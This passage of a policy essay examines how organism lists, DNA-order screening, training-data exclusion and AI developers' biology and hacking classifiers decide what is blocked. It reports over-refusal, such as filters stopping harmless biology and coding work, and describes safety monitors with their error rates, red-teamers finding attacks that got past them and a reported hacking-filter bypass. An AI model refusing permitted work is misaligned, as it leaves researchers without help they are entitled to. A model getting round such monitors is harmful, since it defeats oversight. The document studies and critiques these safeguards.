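The exemption probably doesn't let a developer serve listed users. OFAC's regulations generally limit it to works that already exist, and a chatbot writes new text on request. But the exemption is good evidence that Congress did not want sanctions to restrict what people can read.

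The criminal law on helping terrorist groups makes a similar distinction. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving listed groups training or expert advice, even about peaceful methods, but it noted that the law did not cover people who speak about a group independently of it. A developer may still have its own reasons to refuse some of these conversations, such as requests for recruitment material. But sanctions law doesn't require it to refuse every conversation that mentions a listed name, and doing so would turn away journalists, students, bank staff checking a customer, and anyone in Ramirez's position who wants to know why their name set off an alert.

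Names are not much use for detecting sanctions evasion either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to help obtain goods with civilian and military uses despite European trade controls. The requests, such as price quotes and supplier searches, seemed "individually mundane", and Anthropic had to look at the whole pattern before it banned the account.

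### Anthropic's five biology cases

The same publication describes five cases in which Anthropic banned accounts used for biological research. The bans depended heavily on where the users were and how they hid their location, although news reports presented the cases as possible bioweapons work.

| Research | What Anthropic's safety classifiers did |
|---|---|
| A grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests |
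| Plans to adapt bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| A grant application about how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Let it through, and Claude drafted the application in about an hour |
| A collection of animal venom components, for designing painkillers and other drugs | Largely let it through |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely let it through |

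In the first two cases, the classifiers did what people usually expect of a biosecurity filter. They restricted research that could help with vaccines but could also make a virus more dangerous. In the first case, Anthropic was more concerned because the work was planned for a military institute.

In the last three cases, by contrast, a scientist in a permitted country could probably have asked for the same help and kept the account. Anthropic says that its classifier let the venom and toxin work through "by design", because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause catastrophes. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. The smallpox-related work was about weakening a virus, and it reached Claude through a reseller whose account concealed its origin.

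Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intentions, since anyone in a banned region has to do it to use Claude at all, whatever they are working on. The toxin researcher's behaviour is more suspicious, because he or she also told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins and viral proteins were involved. Even that could have been an attempt to protect unpublished results.

Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names and countries, partly because it was uncertain about their aims. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. In CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to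 use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips described all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic's own account calls most of them ordinary civilian science.

The regional ban goes further than US sanctions. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, lists China, Iran and Russia among the excluded regions. The United States has a near-total embargo on Iran, but American companies can still sell many services to customers in China. Excluding China was Anthropic's own choice, and a Chinese biologist who wants the country taken off the company's list has no equivalent of OFAC's petition process.

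One reason for such a rule is that a company can't inspect a foreign laboratory, and some governments have hidden weapons programmes behind civilian research. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union, where thousands of scientists worked on biological weapons without knowing the programme's purpose. A user's sincere account of their own work might therefore be wrong. But the ban stops determined users only briefly. The operator of the platform in the first case was back within days.

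Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably recognise intent in technical dual-use research, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting would at least let researchers present evidence about their work, which makes no difference under the regional ban.

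## Organism lists as filters for DNA orders and training data

Companies that make DNA to order have to work out whether the genetic sequence a customer sends, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, comes from something dangerous. The official lists name organisms and toxins, but an order doesn't have to mention either, so somebody has to turn the names into sequences and decide how similar an order must be to one of them to be flagged. TransUnion had a similar matching problem when its software flagged innocent people because their names resembled names on a sanctions list.

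Some developers of biological AI models have adopted this method to exclude training data. They train their models on protein or DNA sequences, so to leave out a virus they must find its sequences among billions of others.

### Turning names into sequences

The US government first gave DNA suppliers formal guidance on screening orders in 2010. The health department had published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), to make it harder for people with bad intentions to exploit commercial DNA synthesis. The final guidance was voluntary, and the industry turned it into its own standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

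The 2010 guidance asked suppliers to check orders against the list of select agents. The list names organisms but doesn't include their sequences, so the software searches a database that records which organism each known sequence came from. If the closest sequence in the database (the "best match") belongs to a select agent, the software flags the order. The supplier then asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and can still fill the order if the answers are satisfactory.

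A vaccine laboratory's order for an Ebola virus gene would be flagged, but the laboratory could explain why it needs the gene and still get it. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user usually has no similar way to explain the request and get an answer.

The best-match rule helps with the problem that most of a dangerous organism's genes are harmless. Bacteria need genes for copying DNA and digesting food, and close relatives have nearly identical versions. The anthrax bacterium shares much of its genome with common soil bacteria, so a supplier that flagged everything resembling anthrax DNA would flag many orders for ordinary bacteriology research. Under the best-match rule, a gene from a soil bacterium will usually match the soil bacterium most closely and pass. Sometimes the two versions are identical, and software cannot tell which organism the customer had in mind. A 2024 federal framework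 dealt with this by exempting any sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism.

A test based on listed organisms also misses some harmful genes, because some genes from unlisted organisms contribute to disease and a gene can become more harmful in a new setting. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) gave this as a reason for revising the 2010 guidance to cover sequences of concern. The revised guidance also covered benchtop machines that print genetic material inside a laboratory, and RNA, because laboratories routinely convert RNA to DNA and back.

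*Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) warns that AI protein design software could produce sequences that work like a known toxin but don't look like one. Comparing an order with known sequences is a weak test for these, which is another reason to look beyond the list.

The wider definition is harder to apply. Anyone can look up whether an organism is a select agent, but deciding whether a gene contributes to disease takes expert judgement, and experts may disagree. The 2024 framework put off most of that work. Under it, suppliers were asked to "make efforts" to screen for harmful sequences from unregulated organisms, and a government group was to settle a broader definition by October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

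Before that deadline passed, the executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a health department web page. The framework tied federal life-science funding to buying from suppliers that screened orders.

Different organizations maintain the databases used to screen DNA orders, so one supplier can flag an order that another clears. NIH runs GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, keeps a database of regulated pathogens drawn from several governments' lists. Some companies sell screening software with its own databases.

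### The rules at the end of 2026

The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the executive order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats, sets out the main rules:

- Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
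- These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (genetic letters) with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

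NIST's new role changes who decides what counts as dangerous. Suppliers and software companies have been largely free to choose their own databases and thresholds. One official list should make screening more consistent, but a mistake in it could affect every federally funded laboratory.

NIST may also struggle to do the work, because the policy makes its duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, is not sure the money will arrive. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Endy still called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, but he thinks some of its key wording is vague and expects the policy to give biosafety officers far more work.

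The requirements are phased in and take full effect in October 2027, so screening in late 2026 still depends largely on suppliers' choices. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

Even when fully in force, the policy won't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. The open letter's signatories want screening to be mandatory throughout the United States, and NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills that would require it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

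### How ESM3-open used the select agent list

ESM3-open is the clearest documented case of the select agent list shaping an AI model's training data. It is the filtered, open version of ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that scientists can use to design new proteins. The models learn from proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. In training, they are given proteins with parts hidden and have to predict the missing parts. The developers' announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, lists 98 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for the largest version and 1.4 billion for the open one, whose weights researchers can download.

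The developers made two lists of proteins to leave out. The first contains about four million sequences that the public database UniProt labels as viral and whose close matches are almost all viral too. The second contains every UniProt sequence from an organism on the select agent list, which came to 147,000 non-viral sequences and another 40,000 viral ones.

They then deleted every sequence in the training data that was sufficiently similar to one on either list. This removed 10.6 million sequences, more than twice as many as the lists contained. That was still a small part of the data, since the model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, according to EvolutionaryScale's public description of it, *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*.

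ESM3 also accepts keywords that describe what a protein should do, and the developers filtered these more heavily. They started with a list of terms related to viruses and toxins, which they did not publish but offer on request. They removed every keyword that contained one of the terms, and every keyword linked only to categories that contained one. They kept keywords that also apply to harmless proteins, such as "extracellular region". The filter removed 9,462 of 68,103 keywords, or 14%.

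The developers handled shared biology carefully in two of these three steps. The virus list left out sequences with close non-viral relatives, and the keyword filter spared ambiguous terms. Their account of the select agent list mentions no such step. A bacterium's entries in UniProt include thousands of everyday proteins, and the similarity search would have removed close copies of these from harmless relatives too. (The model card is vaguer and mentions removing only "some proteins" from listed organisms.)

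The ESM3 developers justified using the select agent list by citing the health department's guidance for DNA suppliers. Congress created the list to regulate laboratories, but it came to be used to screen DNA orders and then to limit what a model could learn. A supplier that finds a match looks into the customer, whereas the ESM3 developers' software deleted matches from the training data without human review.

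### What the 2024 delistings would mean for a trained model

ESM3-open came out in mid-2024, about six months before the US government took five agents, including three *Brucella* species, off the select agent list. The developers have not published an organism-by-organism account of what they removed, but if they followed their stated method, they deleted proteins from those three species, which were still listed. The filter probably removed more, because *Brucella* species are so alike genetically that a similarity search would also catch proteins from species that were never on the list.

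By contrast, taking African horse sickness virus off the select agent list would not have brought it back into the training data, because the developers were removing viruses anyway.

A DNA supplier can respond to a delisting by updating its database, and the next order for a *Brucella* gene will pass. The developers of ESM3-open would have to rebuild the list, restore the deleted proteins and retrain the model. They would then need to repeat their safety tests and probably their outside review. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao et al., 2024) reports that a committee of technical experts found that the benefits of the original release "greatly outweighed any potential risks". Anyone who kept using the old version would still have a model trained without the deleted proteins.

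There is no sign of such an update. In August 2026, 20 months after the delistings, EvolutionaryScale still described the first version as having the same filtering. That may be a reasonable choice, since nobody has shown that the missing *Brucella* proteins make the model worse for anyone, though nobody seems to have checked. The developers' published tests of how filtering affected performance cover viruses and proteins in general, and none isolates the bacteria on the select agent list.

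The same delay applies to additions. If the government listed a new bacterium tomorrow, copies of ESM3-open would go on reflecting the old list.

### Evo 2 and the exclusion of a whole class

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. Its training data leaves out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of living things that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers chose this category instead of using an official list. They wanted to share the model openly without sharing an ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

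This rule needs much less upkeep because whether a virus infects animals doesn't depend on a government list. It also covers viruses that nobody has thought to regulate, including newly discovered ones.

But it excludes many plant viruses that pose no threat to people, as well as adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. It does not cover bacteria, so it does not remove the organisms that cause anthrax and plague. The ESM3 developers used a virus filter together with the select agent list, which covers those bacteria but has problems with shared genes and outdated entries.

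Other developers considered the same risk and kept viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built for studying viruses, which would be of little use without them. Its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and only four are on a CDC list of bioterrorism agents (which is separate from the select agent list). Counting listed names is a poor way to measure risk, but they also make a better argument, that such rare entries probably have little influence on what the model learns.

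### What exclusion cost

The ESM3 developers trained a second model with the same amount of computing power and no filtering, so the effect of the missing data is fairly easy to see. In each row of this table, a perfect score would be 1:

| Task | Unfiltered model | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations affect viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Predicting how mutations affect other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
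| Predicting the shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows show how well the model ranks mutations by their effect, on 28 sets of laboratory results for viral proteins and 189 for other proteins. A score of 0.17 is about what the developers got from a standard table of how often one protein building block replaces another, which contains no information about any particular virus. So the filter removed most of the model's ability to rank viral mutations by their effect and did almost no damage elsewhere.

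Even the unfiltered model wasn't good at the viral task, though. The fall from 0.28 to 0.17 shows that exclusion works, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the unfiltered model would have been.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Evo 2. Excluding the viruses from the training data made the model poor at predicting which genome changes would leave human viruses functional.

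Many of the specialists Carter and colleagues interviewed in 2024 expected that excluding data from training would fail, because the models are supposed to handle proteins they have never seen and so might infer what was left out. Carter and colleagues cite an experiment with OpenFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Its developers left whole groups of shapes out of the training data and found that this had only a limited effect on predictions of those shapes.

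The results are compatible because they concern different tasks. All proteins fold according to the same physical rules, so a model can learn about the shape of a viral protein from non-viral ones. ESM3-open's score for viral protein shapes fell only slightly, as the OpenFold experiment would suggest. The mutations a virus tolerates depend much more on that virus's own evolution, and the missing data made a large difference to predicting them. Whether exclusion works therefore depends on which ability the developer wants to remove.

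The loss also affects defenders. According to the ESM3 announcement, the companies BioNTech and InstaDeep further trained an earlier ESM model on the COVID-19 virus's spike protein, and the model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization named them. Predicting what a mutation does is useful both for spotting dangerous variants and for designing a worse virus.

Further training can also undo data exclusion in a model that anyone can download, so exclusion works best alongside other safeguards.

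### Three keyword lists and one collection of papers

Filtering text used to train models requires a different kind of matching, and the breadth of the list can matter a great deal. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) ran three keyword lists over CORD-19, a large collection of scholarly articles on coronaviruses. The first list was short and designed for high precision, the second contained biosafety terms that people had selected, and the third combined everything. Their software scanned all the text in each record and removed or redacted material after a single match.

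They also tried the lists on 60 prompts, half of them harmful, as part of a filter that counted near matches as well as exact ones:

| Keyword list | CORD-19 records removed | Harmful prompts blocked (of 30) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.46% | 13 | 1 |
| Human-selected | 20.87% | 18 | 2 |
| Combined | 70.40% | 22 | 13 |

Going from the second list to the third blocked four more harmful prompts and 11 more harmless ones. It also more than tripled the amount removed from the articles. With only 30 prompts of each kind, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the increase in false positives is too large to be due to chance.

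The 70% figure is high because CORD-19 is about coronaviruses, and a broad list of virus-related terms was bound to match most of it. The same list would remove a much smaller share of ordinary web pages. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, which required two matching terms, removed about 8% of the documents in a more general collection.

Meng and Zhang also report only how much each list removed. They didn't measure how many of the deleted articles contained anything dangerous, or train a model on what remained. The short list could have missed most of the hazardous material, or there could have been very little to find. But it is hard to believe that 70% of a collection of published coronavirus research would help someone build a weapon. Whatever the combined list is called, a developer who used it would leave out the subject of viruses.

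A filter's mistakes also matter most in this kind of collection. A model trained on the remaining 30% would learn less about COVID-19, and doctors and researchers working on the disease would be most likely to notice.

Meng and Zhang leave the choice of list to the developer, who should weigh the coverage lost against the need to limit exposure to dual-use material. That is sensible advice, but the developer also needs to know what the model could no longer do, and a removal rate doesn't measure that.

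### Sorting data by what a model could learn from it

Bloomfield and colleagues start from that missing part. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by the abilities it could give an AI model. The name echoes the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two systems are unrelated. In outline:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
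| 0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes variants worse than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand |

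The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would run their programs inside a secure computing system that holds the data, and only checked results could leave.

The upper levels differ from level 1 mostly in including "functional" data, meaning measurements that connect a sequence with what the virus does. A genome sequence on its own is usually level 1, but the same sequence with laboratory results on how well the virus infects human cells could be level 3. An organism list can't capture this difference, because the virus has the same name in both cases.

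The levels would also treat existing exclusions quite differently. The virus genomes that the Evo 2 developers left out would mostly be at level 1, the lowest restricted level. The *Brucella* proteins missing from ESM3-open would be at level 0, because the restricted levels cover only viruses. So would data on the anthrax bacterium, although it is a Tier 1 select agent. This follows from the levels' focus on pandemics, since anthrax very rarely spreads from person to person. A developer worried about attacks with agents that don't spread between people would need restrictions beyond these levels.

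Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes a model gains abilities closely related to the data it learns from. It also assumes that functional data matters especially, because genomes alone reveal little about how a virus behaves in a living body. They point out that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will function. If large models can learn enough from sequences, the scheme would have restricted the wrong data and would need revising. They call their examples preliminary and want experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure what changes. The ESM3 comparison is an experiment of this kind, but it removed viral data as a whole, so it can't test the boundaries between levels.

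Each of the four restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something, a phrase that biosafety officers struggled with in the 2024 research policy. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves criticise it as vague when it appears in research rules. They respond that the levels are a first draft, which a proposed Pathogen Data Board would turn into objective rules specifying virus families, types of data and quantities. Names would therefore return, but only as one part of each rule.

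The scheme would apply only to newly created data, so the enormous amount already public would remain unrestricted. Bloomfield and colleagues also want officials to lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when sharing data quickly does the most good. This would have made data on the COVID-19 virus available in early 2020, though too late for any model that had already finished training.

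## The rules OpenAI and Anthropic write for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written their own rules on which biology questions their chatbots may answer. No government has drawn up a list of such questions. Neither company has published the full text of its rules, so outsiders know them mainly from product announcements, help pages and system cards (reports on a new model's tests and safeguards).

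### How OpenAI arrived at three categories

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gives the most detailed account of the company's biology rules. OpenAI published it with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could browse websites and run code. The company had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied its stricter safeguards anyway, because each recent model had been slightly more capable than the last and it thought these small gains could add up.

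The rules came out of threat modelling, which means working out who might attack, how, and where AI would help them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blog post from the previous month, describes early work with academic researchers and specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism. For the agent, the company also consulted a wider group of reviewers, including people from SecureBio, which developed the BioTIER benchmark.

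OpenAI and its advisers concentrated on two dangers. A novice might use the model to obtain or make a known biological threat and release it, or an expert might use it to make or modify one. They then listed the stages an attacker would go through with a known respiratory virus and looked for the "critical" steps, meaning those where failure would stop or badly delay the attacker, that several kinds of attacker would have to take, and where AI could make a large difference.

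The last condition is missing from the select agent criteria, which concern how much harm an organism could do. OpenAI also considered how much its own product would add, which is a better question for an AI developer. But the answer depends on guesses about attackers' motives, resources and persistence, as the company acknowledges. The detailed planning also covered only one kind of virus, so the rules may fit other threats less well.

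The exercise produced a taxonomy with three main categories:

| Category | What it covers | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the checks on DNA orders | Refuse |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that would make a real difference to designing, altering, growing, stabilising or deploying a biological agent that can reproduce | Withhold detailed, practical instructions |
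| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work | Answer in general terms |

The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends mostly on how practical the help is. A student's question about how the Ebola vaccine works is low-risk because it calls for a general explanation, even though Ebola virus is in the top tier of the select agent list. A vaccine developer's request for help growing a virus is high-risk, though OpenAI acknowledges that the high-risk category includes beneficial work.

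OpenAI's published definition of the high-risk category doesn't require the agent to be dangerous, so read literally, it could cover the harmless bacteria that laboratories grow every day. Toxins fall outside the definition because they can't reproduce. The full policy may deal with both points, since OpenAI published only what it called the most important parts.

OpenAI did test for toxins. It had people without a biology background take quizzes on two threats, with and without the AI agent. On abrin, a plant toxin, those with the agent averaged 50.5% and those without it 44.7%. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI concluded that the agent, with its safeguards on, did not make a large difference. The study was designed to detect only large differences, so a smaller benefit is still possible.

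### Two monitors and their mistakes

OpenAI trained the agent to follow the taxonomy. When experienced testers with relevant PhDs wrote prompts meant to draw out forbidden answers, the agent responded safely to 87.9% of them. Because training didn't prevent every unsafe response, OpenAI added two automated monitors that check users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

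A fast topic classifier decides only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning monitor works out which part of the taxonomy the agent's answer belongs to, and so whether the user may see it. OpenAI reported these results:

| Monitor | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, on hard prompts | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use help | 0.838 | 0.647 |

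About a quarter of what the topic classifier passed on wasn't about biology at all. This does little harm, because the only consequence is a second check. Its misses are more serious, since the reasoning monitor never sees them. OpenAI therefore required a recall of at least 0.95 and accepted the precision that came with it. (The labels in this test were synthetic, so the scores show how far the classifier agreed with machine-made labels and not with biologists.)

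The reasoning monitor's mistakes affect users. In the hard test, about 35 of every 100 alarms were false, and the monitor missed about 16 of every 100 answers it should have caught. The test examples, which biologists had labelled by hand, included attacks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases between high and low risk, so a high error rate is unsurprising. The rate in everyday use could be better or worse. Most everyday questions are easier to classify, but so few are dangerous that a large share of alarms could still be false.

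OpenAI says it favoured recall "even at a cost of reduced precision", and that its filters will sometimes block safe uses. The argument for this is that a missed attack could kill many people, while a false alarm usually wastes someone's time.

However, another part of OpenAI's argument weakens its case for favoring recall. The company expects that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, and it bans users it catches doing so. A monitor that misses 16% of individual answers would then have many chances to catch the same person, so OpenAI might be able to tolerate more misses on single answers and block fewer biologists. But the misses may not be independent, because an attacker who has found a trick that works once can use it again. OpenAI treats such tricks as its main concern, which makes its preference for recall easier to defend.

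### Who has read OpenAI's policy

OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, information that the public can't see, including the policy text and the reasoning monitor's step-by-step working. Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of request, and OpenAI patched all of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested early versions.

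OpenAI says the private material made weaknesses easier for the institute to find than they would be for a malicious user. This is some evidence that publishing the rules would help attackers. But the institute had the monitor's reasoning as well as the policy, and nobody has reported how much it would have found with the policy alone.

The institute was looking for harmful answers that got through. OpenAI doesn't describe giving the policy to anyone tasked with finding harmless questions that it blocked. Some testers came across them anyway, and 25 of the 179 submissions from the 16 PhD-level testers were examples of the agent being too cautious.

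The same exercise showed how hard the boundary is to draw. Testers scored their results against checklists based on OpenAI's threat model, and 16 submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed some of these and decided after manual review that others were allowed. It acknowledges that its policy may conflict with the judgement of experts, who don't fully agree with each other, and says it currently errs on the side of refusing.

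The rules were still disrupting users' work in 2026. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a researcher describes leaving the coding agent Codex to work overnight before an August deadline. It stopped with a message that OpenAI takes "special care" with biological research and that eligible researchers can apply for trusted access. Another user, who works on diabetes, complains that the newer model Astra takes extra time over every message and occasionally blocks harmless ones.

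These posts are unverified, and people who have had no trouble seldom write in such threads, so the thread is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The delays do suggest that OpenAI still uses a second check. The quoted message names the subject that caused the block, but not the rule that applied or the part of the work that broke it.

### Fable 5's broad launch

Anthropic began with a much blunter rule, a block on almost all biology, and refined it after launch. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos is Anthropic's name for its most capable class of models, which it at first considered too dangerous to release.

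The rerouting of biology questions brought a swift backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic has since explained that it would otherwise have withheld Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. The earlier release helped programmers but did little for biologists, although the fallback usually gave them a weaker answer instead of none.

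Anthropic then rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution. Staff described harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. The new version went live on 6 August, about eight weeks after the launch.

By comparison, the US government took four years and ten months to remove five agents from the select agent list, but it published the proposal, summarised the comments and answered the objections. Anthropic has not named its outside experts or reported what they objected to, so the public cannot tell whether it took their advice.

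### What the 85% figure means

Biology fallbacks on the test traffic fell 85% after Anthropic's August update to its filter. Of every 100 requests that the original filter diverted, the new version would let about 85 through to Fable 5, so Anthropic must now consider most of those 85 acceptable. If the revised filter still catches everything it should, at most about 15% of the requests that the original diverted were ones that Anthropic wants to block today.

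The new filter's accuracy is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that the revised classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but does not report its recall or how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

Anthropic has also measured the improvement in two different ways. The August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's announcement of the next version, says the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That later claim could be true even if the filter had improved greatly on medical questions and hardly at all on university research.

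Some of the remaining false positives are deliberate. Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary, so Anthropic keeps the safety margin described earlier and starts blocking before the point where dual-use requests begin.

Like OpenAI's recall target, the margin reduces misses but causes more false alarms. A developer can narrow the margin by accepting more risk or by building a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic says the August version is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which would let the company narrow the margin without taking on more risk. Outsiders can't check whether that happened without figures for recall.

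### What biologists still can't use

After the update, the filter still largely blocked virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research. The filter therefore restricts experts the most. Patients can ask about test results and students can ask about textbooks, but a scientist designing a drug gets the weaker model.

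Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 cover much more than its earlier ones because the model can do more. The company says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic had explained some of its earlier decisions by saying that its classifier was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, but a filter aimed only at novices would miss sophisticated attackers.

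Molecular design is the clearest example of how these restrictions hold back researchers. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein, so finding a molecule that attaches well is an early step in making a drug. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anthropic had it design such molecules for 12 target proteins, and nearly half of the designs worked in tests by outside laboratories, compared with a typical 10–15%.

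One of the targets was a protein from Nipah virus, which the US government moved into the top tier of the select agent list in 2024. A molecule that attaches to that protein could be the start of a treatment. A scientist who asked the public version for the same help would reach an Opus model instead.

The filters seem to hurt performance less outside biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the latest pair of models, which again differ only in their safeguards. On scientific research tasks, the restricted version scored 74.6% and the vetted version 75.3%. The gap was wider when the previous pair took a coding test (55.8% and 60.9%), perhaps because some of those tasks looked like hacking.

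The arrangement was still in place at the end of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology questions go to Opus 5 and flagged hacking questions to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has a newer Opus model, 5.5. Anthropic may be avoiding Opus 5.5 because of its abilities. With its safeguards off, it scored 82.6% on a protein design test, higher than Mythos 5.1, so sending it flagged biology questions might defeat the purpose of rerouting them.

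### Hacking rules and the government's part in them

Anthropic's filters cover four areas: biology, offensive hacking, attempts to copy the model and some kinds of AI development.

The hacking rules have also become narrower. Since version 5.1, Fable may look for security flaws in software, but it won't write code that exploits them. Anthropic expects this and other changes to make its hacking filters intervene about 60% less per session in its programming tool. Penetration testing, which defenders fought to protect from the export control on intrusion software, still goes to a weaker model. Unlike the export control, Anthropic's rules let a blocked tester get help from Opus or apply for verification.

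An earlier change made the hacking filter stricter. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model and approved its return. Around the time Fable 5 returned, someone reported a way past its hacking filter. Anthropic found that the technique led only to routine defensive work, and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, "working closely with the government".

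By Anthropic's own account, the new block prevented very little harm because anyone could get the same result elsewhere. It may have had other benefits, such as showing officials that Anthropic would fix reported gaps quickly. A developer also has a strong reason to cooperate when the government can take its model off the market. In this case, officials influenced what a private filter blocks without the published proposal and public comments that usually come with a change to the select agent list.

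### Protecting the public or the company

Anthropic gives the danger of large cyberattacks and bioweapons as the main reason for its safeguards. The blocks on biology and hacking fit that explanation. The other two blocks also protect the company's business.

Fable's filters look for attempts at distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This includes attempts to extract Fable's summarised reasoning. Anthropic calls distillation a safety risk because the copy might be released without adequate safeguards. That is a serious argument, since a copy with Fable's biology skills would be much more dangerous without Fable's filters. But a cheap copy would also take customers from Anthropic, and the company would want to prevent that even if the copy were safe.

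The block on AI development is harder to explain by safety alone. It covers what Anthropic calls a "narrow set" of tasks, such as building systems that train large models across many computers, designing AI chips, and writing kernels (small programs that run calculations efficiently) for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic's help page gives no separate reason for it. One possible reason in the public interest is to avoid speeding up less cautious developers, but the people most likely to ask for this help include Anthropic's competitors, whether or not they are cautious.

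This rule could also affect scientists. Mythos 5.1 wrote custom kernels that made seven open biology models, including the DNA model Evo 2, run up to 2.5 times faster on a widely used Nvidia chip. A laboratory that wanted the same improvement on less common hardware might have its request blocked, depending on which chips Anthropic counts as non-standard.

A rule written from mixed motives can still be right, but outside scrutiny of it is more useful, because a company has less reason to correct an error that benefits it. This is a practical concern because Anthropic charges for blocked requests in biology, distillation and AI development, though not in hacking. Anthropic explains that false positives are rarest in those three categories, but its help page doesn't give the rates.

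### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built its nuclear filter from indicators that the US National Nuclear Security Administration supplied, so officials helped to set the criteria from the start.

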